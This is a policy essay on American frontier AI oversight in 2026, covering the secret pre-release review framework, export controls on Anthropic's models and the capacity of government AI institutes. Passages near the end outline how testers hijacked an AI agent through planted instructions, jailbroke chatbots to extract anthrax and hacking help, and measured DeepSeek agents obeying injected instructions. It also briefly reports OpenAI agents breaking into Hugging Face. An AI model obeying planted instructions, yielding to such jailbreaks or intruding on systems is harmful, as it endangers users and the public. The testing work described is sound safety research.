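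Frazier wants performance standards too. For frontier AI, such a standard might require that a model not give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Testing whether a model meets that standard takes biologists, engineers skilled at drawing out a model's capabilities, and access to the model itself, so performance standards need more expert staff than the paperwork they would replace. Zwolinski notes that governments cannot choose outcomes directly. They can only pass laws and set up institutions and hope that the result follows. He makes this point against Klein and Thompson, but it is just as much a problem for AEI.

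The free-market reply is that private experts could do the checking. Under one proposal, the government would set safety goals and license independent verifiers, and companies that volunteered for a check would gain reputation and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, an article on a law and economics blog, sees the appeal but doubts that the scheme would remove the need for a regulator. The verifiers would need licences, access to secret systems and the authority to demand information and withdraw certificates, so the scheme "depends on a fairly robust enforcement apparatus". They would also be paid by the companies they judged, as credit-rating agencies are. New York's developers pay for DIGIT too, but they cannot switch to a more lenient office.

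Stout prefers clear rules against particular misuses, and perhaps identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. This approach would need only a smaller agency. An AI institute would still have to work out which capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict, and the rules would do little about a model that escapes control inside the company that made it.

Time limits have a similar weakness. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, a submission from the pro-technology Abundance Institute, report that two out of three federal permitting reviews exceed the two-year statutory limit. Congress set that limit only in 2023, so many of the late reviews probably began before it. Even so, a deadline can make officials work faster, but it doesn't add staff. If the deadline ends in automatic approval, an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined.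 Defenders of deadlines can answer that an agency without one has little reason to set priorities, which is a good argument for having both the deadline and the staff.

Sunset clauses need the fewest experts, and they suit a field where rules go out of date quickly. But Congress passes few laws, so an AI rule could lapse because nobody found time to consider it, and every renewal would give companies another chance to lobby.

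### Whether weakness protects an agency

The critics are right to assume that an agency with little power is harder to capture, or at least less worth capturing, but an agency with little knowledge is easier to capture. Calabria, in an article carried by the libertarian Cato Institute, says special interests have the most influence when a subject is so complex that regulators depend on the industry to understand it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a formal model of this situation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm that holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do. The agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. A government without its own testers is in much the same position with frontier AI, because officials cannot check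 a developer's claim that a safeguard works or that a proposed rule would ruin the company.

Keeping companies at a distance does not help. Tai (2019) points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that companies produce useful information when they try to influence a regulator, because they expect to benefit. An agency that shuts out the influence also loses the information. Reiss (2014) objects to calling a close relationship "capture", because a firm often knows things that nobody else does and has more reason to share them with a friendly regulator. Both arguments are stronger when the agency can check what companies tell it.

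Calabria's remedy is simple rules that officials can apply without asking the industry to explain them. New York's law has two such rules. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and it puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies have little room to argue about these numbers, and the revenue threshold spares the start-ups Frazier worries about. But the amount of computing is only a rough sign of danger, and a cheaply trained model can catch up with an expensive one, as DeepSeek's did. Simple rules therefore make an agency less dependent on companies but leave out much of what it would need to know.

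Expert staff can be captured too. Testers may come from AI companies, hope to return, and see risks much as their former colleagues do. The critics' fear is most plausible when a single office has both the most expertise and the most authority. Congress could separate these roles by having an institute test models and report its findings while someone else decides whether to hold a model back. Chilson and Smith made a related request in 2025, asking the administration to turn the American institute into a plain standards body and leave controversial policy decisions to elected officials. Companies would have less to gain from capturing such an institute, though they would still want a favourable report. The drawback is that its warnings might not lead to action.

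### Making companies pay afterwards

Liability is the most promising of AEI's alternatives because it requires government to know the least. A company that expects to pay for harm its model causes has a reason to take precautions, and it can choose them using knowledge that no official has. Liability also lets companies release harmless products without waiting for permission.

The incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so any precaution that removes the risk for less than that is worth taking. But the developer can lose at most the $500 billion it has, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Economists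 call a defendant in this position judgment-proof.

The incentive from liability works much better for smaller disasters. New York's law counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The richest developers could pay for an accident at that threshold, so liability could give them a useful incentive to prevent many of the accidents that legislators call catastrophic.

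Defenders of liability can also answer that Congress could require developers to buy insurance, and that insurers would want to inspect a model before covering it. But that would bring back review before release, with insurers as the reviewers, and they would need skilled testers to set a price. No private insurer could pay out $10 trillion either, so the public would still bear the worst part of the risk.

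Lobbying could also weaken liability. Chilson and Smith share AEI's dislike of rules made in advance, yet they also asked for a law limiting developers' liability for damage that other people do with their models. They argue that developers cannot foresee every use, that they would cripple their models to avoid lawsuits, and that small developers would suffer most. This argument is reasonable for everyday misuse but much less so for help with a biological weapon, because the developer knows about that danger and can test for it before release.

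An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go a long way towards what they asked for. It would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed it, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic supported a rival bill, and experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. New York's law keeps existing rights to sue but creates no new ones. If a government gave up review before release and then passed a shield like the Illinois one, a careless developer could release a model unchecked and might owe nothing if it caused a catastrophe.

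## The case that procedure protects the public, and the American events of 2026

Abundance writers and free-market critics disagree about how strong a regulator should be, but both treat procedure mainly as a burden. Defenders of procedure worry more about the official who can keep a company's most valuable product off the market. That official might use the power to help a friend or hurt an enemy, or might get the facts wrong, and the people affected need a way to find out and object.

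### What published rules are for

Suppose an agency holds back one company's model for a month and clears a rival's in a week. The agency may have found a real danger in the first model, or it may have been favouring the rival. If it has published its criteria, anyone can ask whether both models faced the same test. If it has to give reasons, the first company can respond to them, perhaps by fixing the fault. A congressional committee can use a record of who met whom to begin an inquiry, and a court can overturn a decision that breaks the agency's own rules.

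Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued over the American government's secret rules for reviewing AI models. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that without these checks, Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, courts cannot review an action they cannot identify, and a company left out of the programme cannot learn why.

Companies also need rules so that they can plan. A developer that starts training a model in March wants some idea of whether it can sell the model in September. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the technology industry had bet heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach, but by the end of June 2026 part of it was longing for Biden-style regulation.

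Access to courts protects companies better than it protects the public. A developer has a strong reason to sue if an agency wrongly blocks its model, but the people put at risk when an agency wrongly clears a model usually don't know about the mistake. Lawsuits would therefore add to the pressure on officials to approve models, which is a good reason not to rely on courts alone.

Published criteria and reasons do more to protect the public, because outside researchers can read them and point out what a test missed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 records of what the agents did. This took roughly six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that these researchers cannot tell whether the government's review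 would test for the same failure.

### A licence to publish

American law may require some of these safeguards. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which is a ban imposed before publication instead of a penalty afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under Justice Potter Stewart's test, the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a district judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

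A licensing scheme is a milder kind of prior restraint. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out the four safeguards that courts expect of one: clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, a prompt decision, the applicant's right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal there. The Supreme Court developed these safeguards in cases on other subjects, including a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors. Mark and Scher want government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market, so they have no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

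Whether any of this applies to AI depends on whether a model is speech. The nearest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and in the 1990s challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal court agreed that his source code, which programmers read and discuss, was protected. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher treat a model's weights like object code, since nobody discusses trillions of individual numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes the same view.

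An essay in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as something close to pure speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a safety law restricts weights because of what the weights can do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even for source code.

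The distinction between doing and expressing is hard to maintain in practice. A model's help with a biological weapon would consist largely of text, and a rule against producing that text looks like a rule about content, the kind courts examine most strictly. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could still survive. They cite a 2010 decision that let Congress forbid even training in peaceful activities for designated terrorist groups, without proof of an imminent attack. They are less sure that rules aimed at loss of control would survive, because a judge might find the risk speculative.

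*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) gives the most sensible advice, which is to build the protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. The protections would be worth having even if judges ruled that they are not. The requirement to decide promptly also supports the case for state capacity. An agency with too few testers cannot meet it, so understaffing could become a constitutional defect as well as a practical one.

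Mark and Scher expect more trouble from administrative law. A licensing scheme would need a new act of Congress, and the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. In 2026 the executive branch went ahead without a new act or the usual rulemaking.

### Mythos and the June order

At the start of 2026, the federal government regularly examined models before release only through CAISI's voluntary agreements. That changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The company tightly limited access to the model because of its hacking ability.

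Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to review such models. Trump held it back, saying it could stifle innovation. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, cites media reports that credit the delay largely to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days, and nobody had to explain in public why 30 days was enough.

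Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive it early, often to strengthen their own defences. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, only a consultative role.

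The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon, or that was likely to escape its developer's control, would fall outside the scheme unless it was also good at hacking.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order's section on frontier models rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A closing clause, like those in many executive orders, establishes that the order creates no right to sue.

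Two legal commentators found opposite faults within a week. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, liked the structure but regretted that it was optional. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Both criticisms can be right, because when participation is formally voluntary, a company that gives in to pressure has no government decision to challenge in court.

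### Ninety minutes' notice

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails for public use. Reports soon followed that users could get round the guardrails. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer.

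Commerce did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained it a few days later. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, reported the letter's stated concern that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic disagreed, saying the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

The letter's likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had done this fairly often with chip sales to China, usually for named customers, but never with an AI model or so broadly. Congress exempted most decisions under the law from the usual public comment and court review,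 though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

Legally, the June letter did not contradict the executive order's promise of no licensing, although critics say it did. The promise limits only the section of the order in which it appears, and Commerce used a different law. Still, a company reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have thought the promise gave it more protection.

Commerce first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or giving the criteria for choosing them. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a notice that day, which the programmer Willison (2026) reposted, Anthropic gave no reason for the change and said it would begin restoring access the next day.

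An earlier dispute made this one look worse. In February the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Some observers suspected that the June order was further punishment, but the administration's allies denied it. Just Security argued that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, how a company could remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

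Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order to Anthropic. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary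 in name only. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products in 90 minutes will probably agree to such a request.

The framework that the executive order had called for did not yet exist. On 3 August the White House announced that officials had finished it, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had made the hacking test secret but not the framework, so policymakers expected to read it. But an official told them that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

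Staff briefed invited companies the next day, and some of the contents then leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government would keep the models it tests in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, although testing earlier versions could save time.

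Excluding open models means that releases nobody can reverse escape the review. Officials may have had a legal reason for the exclusion. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating such models. There may also have been lobbying. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff attended the meetings and that the company's chief executive, an advocate of open models, had met Trump the week before. There is no evidence that the meeting with Trump changed the text, but a published record of comments on the draft would let outsiders judge whether it did.

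The secrecy hurt smaller companies. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds, the covered models or the trusted partners, and Semafor reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Semafor also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the text. Public choice critics fear that a powerful regulator will favour the firms it knows best, and secrecy made that easier here. Both they and the defenders of procedure want the rules published.

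In July the White House also launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which AI companies and others share newly found software flaws. It depends on a law that protects companies from liability when they share such information, and that protection was due to expire on 30 September. Members of Congress had to decide whether to renew it, but they had not seen the programme's terms either.

Protect Democracy asked for the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. That month more than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter that Semafor reported. On 30 October the government refused, withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Most of the other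 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The first is dated 25 June, the day before GPT-5.6 appeared and five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules.

The refusal also seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. The government now says releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, and relies on an exemption that covers only properly classified information. Either someone classified the document after August or the official was wrong about its status. The only record the government identifies as covering its legal authority is a draft order from May, which it is also withholding.

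In October, Adam Conner was still asking in Lawfare which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI institute tests many of the same models. Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, also wrote the Center's critique, so the two articles count as one critic's view.

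### Why the government wanted speed and secrecy

The administration had a serious case for acting fast. If foreign intelligence officers could remove the guardrails from Fable 5, each day of access gave them more time to find holes in American systems. If Commerce had held a public hearing first, it would have revealed to attackers that the method worked. The Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts this administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

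Secrecy about the hacking test is also easy to defend. A published threshold would show a developer how to train a model to score just below it, and publishing the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about weaknesses in other people's systems. The government says it chose trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies supplied for national security purposes. A list of the utilities and banks holding an unreleased hacking model could also help a thief decide where to break in.

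These reasons justify hiding the test questions, the threshold and perhaps the partners' names. They are much weaker reasons to hide how the process works, who decides, how long it takes and what a company can do if it disagrees. The White House evidently saw some benefit in publicity, since officials told companies in August that they planned a public event to promote the framework, though they would not release the framework itself.

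### Whether this was state capacity

In June, a small number of officials saw a danger, used their judgement and acted within days, with no impact statement or comment period. At first glance this looks like what abundance writers ask for, but state capacity means more than speed.

American state capacity looks weaker under Lindvall and Teorell's definition, which concerns whether a policy produces the intended result. Commerce wanted to keep two models away from foreign military intelligence. It managed that only through a shutdown for everyone, including American defenders who could have used the models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If Anthropic was right that other companies' models had the same weakness, a foreign spy could have switched to one of those. Commerce has never published evidence that would settle the point. Stratfor, a geopolitical consultancy, warned in *From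 Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

The government also seems to have had little information of its own. The Brennan Center writes that another company apparently told Commerce about the loophole, and that Commerce acted before the classified test could have been running. Three agencies had to build that test. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, the NSA had lost leaders in a political purge, and the Treasury knows bank security but has little background in AI.

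"Power without capacity" is therefore the better description of what happened in June. Like Lindvall and Teorell's Red Queen, Commerce had the power to give an order but little ability of its own to tell how dangerous the model was. The GPT-5.6 case is harder to judge. The model went from limited launch to clearance in 12 days, well within the order's 30, and the testers may have done excellent work in that time. But nobody outside can know, because the government did not publish what it tested or what it found.

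Abundance writers can fairly answer that this was never their programme. Pahlka wants Congress to set the goal and skilled staff to pursue it, but in 2026 Congress had set no goal and the agencies were losing skilled staff. A defender of procedure would reply that officials get discretion before anyone knows how well they will use it, and that the discretion remains when a different president takes office. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. It also imagines the White House holding up one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but under the present secrecy it is hard to see how anyone would find out.

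### Checks that would cost little time

Much of the delay that abundance writers complain about comes from steps an agency must finish before it may act. Several useful checks can happen after the agency acts, or need to be done only once.

Officials could publish the framework quickly, since it is already written, runs to seven pages, and could have anything sensitive blacked out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Officials would write the criteria once and could keep the partners' names secret. A rural hospital could then see whether it qualified, and a committee of Congress with access to the names could check whether each partner met the criteria.

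Requiring the government to explain an emergency order need not delay it either. Commerce already wrote Anthropic a letter explaining its concern. A rule could require a public version of such a letter within, say, two weeks. By then the company would usually have fixed the fault or taken the model down.

Court review can also follow the action. The film censorship decision of 1965 let a state hold back a film briefly while a judge considered it, but required the state to go to court promptly and prove its case. Under a similar AI law, Commerce could stop a release at once, but its order would lapse after a fixed number of days unless a judge extended it. The judge could read classified evidence in private. Such a rule might have ended the controls on Fable 5 in less than 18 days, or made the government show why they should last longer. The Center for American Progress proposes something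 similar, with a temporary power to restrict models alongside mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override the president. Only Congress can make such limits binding, and a later president could revoke an executive order that contained them.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to act as independent assessors. They have secure buildings, cleared staff and existing contracts with the agencies concerned, and they take no money from AI developers. The Federation admits that another step adds time but thinks the delay is manageable. It models the arrangement on FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. That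 is not an encouraging example, because companies have often waited a year or more for FedRAMP approval. Assessors could avoid most of that delay by checking the test itself and a sample of finished reviews once or twice a year, instead of adding a step to every review.

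## What the government AI institutes have been able to do

Independent assessors would only be checking tests that a government body had already run, so much depends on how good those tests are. The three bodies with a record to judge are CAISI in the US Commerce Department, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Broadly, the British body has expertise but no power to compel anyone, while the European one has legal power, though it is narrower than it sounds. CAISI has little of either, although its testers did good work before the centre's troubles in 2026.

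| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year (November 2026); about $15 million with a loan (financial year 2026) | £66 million a year (by mid-2026); another £120 million announced (October 2026) | Comes out of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Enough money for about 28 specialists (estimate, 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (by mid-2026) | More than 140 planned, for all its work (May 2024) |
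| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies | No general right |
| Legal power over companies | None of its own | None | Demands for documents and model access, recalls, fines (since 2 August 2026) |
| Published output | No longer publishes its model reports (November 2026) | Publishes research but keeps much of it private (May 2026) | Guidance and a code of practice (July 2025) |

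### Britain's experts and Europe's powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best equipped of the three, with £66 million a year and priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) put its total government backing at £360 million, and *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, October 2026) announced a further £120 million. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools.

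None of this gives the institute a right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it depends on the companies' goodwill and that its early access has been under threat. Its skill has earned it a lot of goodwill, though, and in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave Mythos for safety testing. It is less clear how much the companies tell the institute about their work. The institute says it has privileged access to their development approaches, while The New York Times reported that its researchers learn nothing about how the top models are trained.

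The US government may now influence this access too. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI law. The lack of statutory powers for model access was second on the list, which also included the lack of a power to stop a model. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported in early December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that the leading companies are in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to their technology if it regulated alone.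 A week earlier the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) had offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, without requiring them to accept it.

Europe has tried what Reynolds fears. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If these do not settle whether a company has complied, or if officials suspect a risk on a European scale, Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. The company must then give them access through an API or the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask for safeguards or for the model's withdrawal. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

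The EU AI Act doesn't require a company to wait for the European AI Office to test a model before launching it. The company evaluates its own model, and the office can step in if it has grounds. Only some of the office's staff supervise models, while others fund research and promote the European AI industry. In April, Anthropic did not include the office among those it chose to test Mythos.

Four months is too short to show how the office will use its new powers, but the next few launches will test Reynolds's argument. If companies keep releasing their best models in Europe and answer the office's demands, the fear that a British law would drive them away will look weak. Reynolds's argument will look stronger if they start holding models back from Europe.

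### CAISI's two budgets

News reports put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while IFP puts it at about $15 million. Both are right for the 2026 financial year. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, and the higher figure adds about half of a $10 million loan that covered 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for upgrades to government technology.

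The loan period ended with the financial year on 30 September 2026. The president's budget for 2027 asked Congress for $27 million: $11 million to keep the centre going and $16 million for faster testing, work on Chinese models and tracking AI progress. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, still put the allocation at $10 million a year. Unless Congress acts on the request, the centre has about a third less to spend than it had in the summer, although the government wanted far more from it over the past year.

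IFP estimated what the centre would need to do the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. Its researchers talked to leading evaluation organisations and compared staffing with bodies such as the British institute. They put the cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 plus benefits, offices and other overheads. $10 million would pay for about 28 specialists, with nothing left for computers.

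| What an "equipped" centre would pay for | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Tracking AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Managers and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing | about $32 million |
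| Total | up to $84 million |

The first four lines total $52 million, enough for about 150 specialists if all of it went on staff. IFP also estimated that a "limited" centre would cost $26 million, close to what the president requested. That centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, checking for help with weapons, hacking ability, and Chinese propaganda and backdoors, but it would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners.

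The $84 million estimate looks more likely to be too low than too high. IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or just under $6 million a year. Testing an AI agent properly means letting it attempt long tasks many times, which uses a lot of computing power. IFP also assumes that most tests will last many years before they need major changes, so that staff can move from building tests to running them, but models have outgrown tests much faster than that.

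The Federation of American Scientists estimated a wider range, $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set the centre up. Its plan includes a secure computing site where the government could hold a company's model weights, protected from theft by foreign states. The site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 200,000 that one company used for training. Security is the main difficulty, and until someone builds such a site, CAISI can't safely examine the inside of the most sensitive models.

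IFP adds that the centre would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its own institute. That comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model costs about as much in Washington as in London.

### What the testers found

Both institutes have found serious faults despite their small budgets. CAISI's best-documented success came in 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, and CAISI staff later found two new security holes in the released version. The holes looked useless on their own because OpenAI had other defences in place. The testers got round those defences by hijacking the agent, which means planting instructions in material it reads so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The combined attack could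 take over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time. OpenAI said its engineers fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

That summer the British institute tried to break a different part of the same product, the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent from helping someone make a biological weapon. It also tested GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI gave the institute's testers versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and let them read the reasoning of the monitor that decides what to block. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company responded with software fixes, stricter enforcement and further training for its monitors.

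OpenAI wrote both accounts, so they probably favor the company. But the access went well beyond what the public gets, and no law required it. A company seems very unlikely to volunteer the inner workings of its monitor to an office it expects to fine it.

In April 2026 the British institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute may well have had the model before the announcement, so its testing could have taken longer than six days. In work from the same spring, it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The models could complete the attack much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos, so these findings mattered mostly to the people defending networks, and security experts cited them widely.

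The institute's red team, which attacks AI systems as an adversary would, also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The New York Times watched four experts ask a chatbot, which the newspaper agreed not to name, how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a full recipe. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back.

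The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This reflects the testers' skill, but it would be a problem for an agency with the power to block releases, because a rule against serious gaps would have blocked all of those models. Such an agency would need to specify how many hours of expert effort a safeguard should withstand, and for which dangers. No institute has yet had to set such a number.

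CAISI could test Chinese models without asking permission because their developers let people download them. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model did better on almost all of them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI published the results, which helped anyone choosing a model for a bank or a hospital, but it could not make DeepSeek change anything.

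A later project took much longer. CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, announced a partnership in February 2025, and their first test, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Specialists with doctorates reviewed the questions. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. More worryingly, models often recognised that a question was potentially dangerous and answered it anyway, and they were no more willing to answer when the benefits were high and the risks low.

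The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, but Scale published the results. Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake doesn't make the test wrong, and CAISI's involvement is some protection, but a centre with more staff could have built and published the test itself.

### How CAISI lost ground in 2026

In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that CAISI, despite its small budget, had consistently produced rigorous evaluations and had strong credibility with industry and government. CAISI had earned that reputation over about two years.

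In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office who had come to government from MITRE. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been a stopgap from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who already ran the whole National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

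The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Meanwhile OpenAI, whose products the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might have good reason to want this, because a competent tester in Washington makes a sudden shutdown like the one Anthropic suffered in June less likely.

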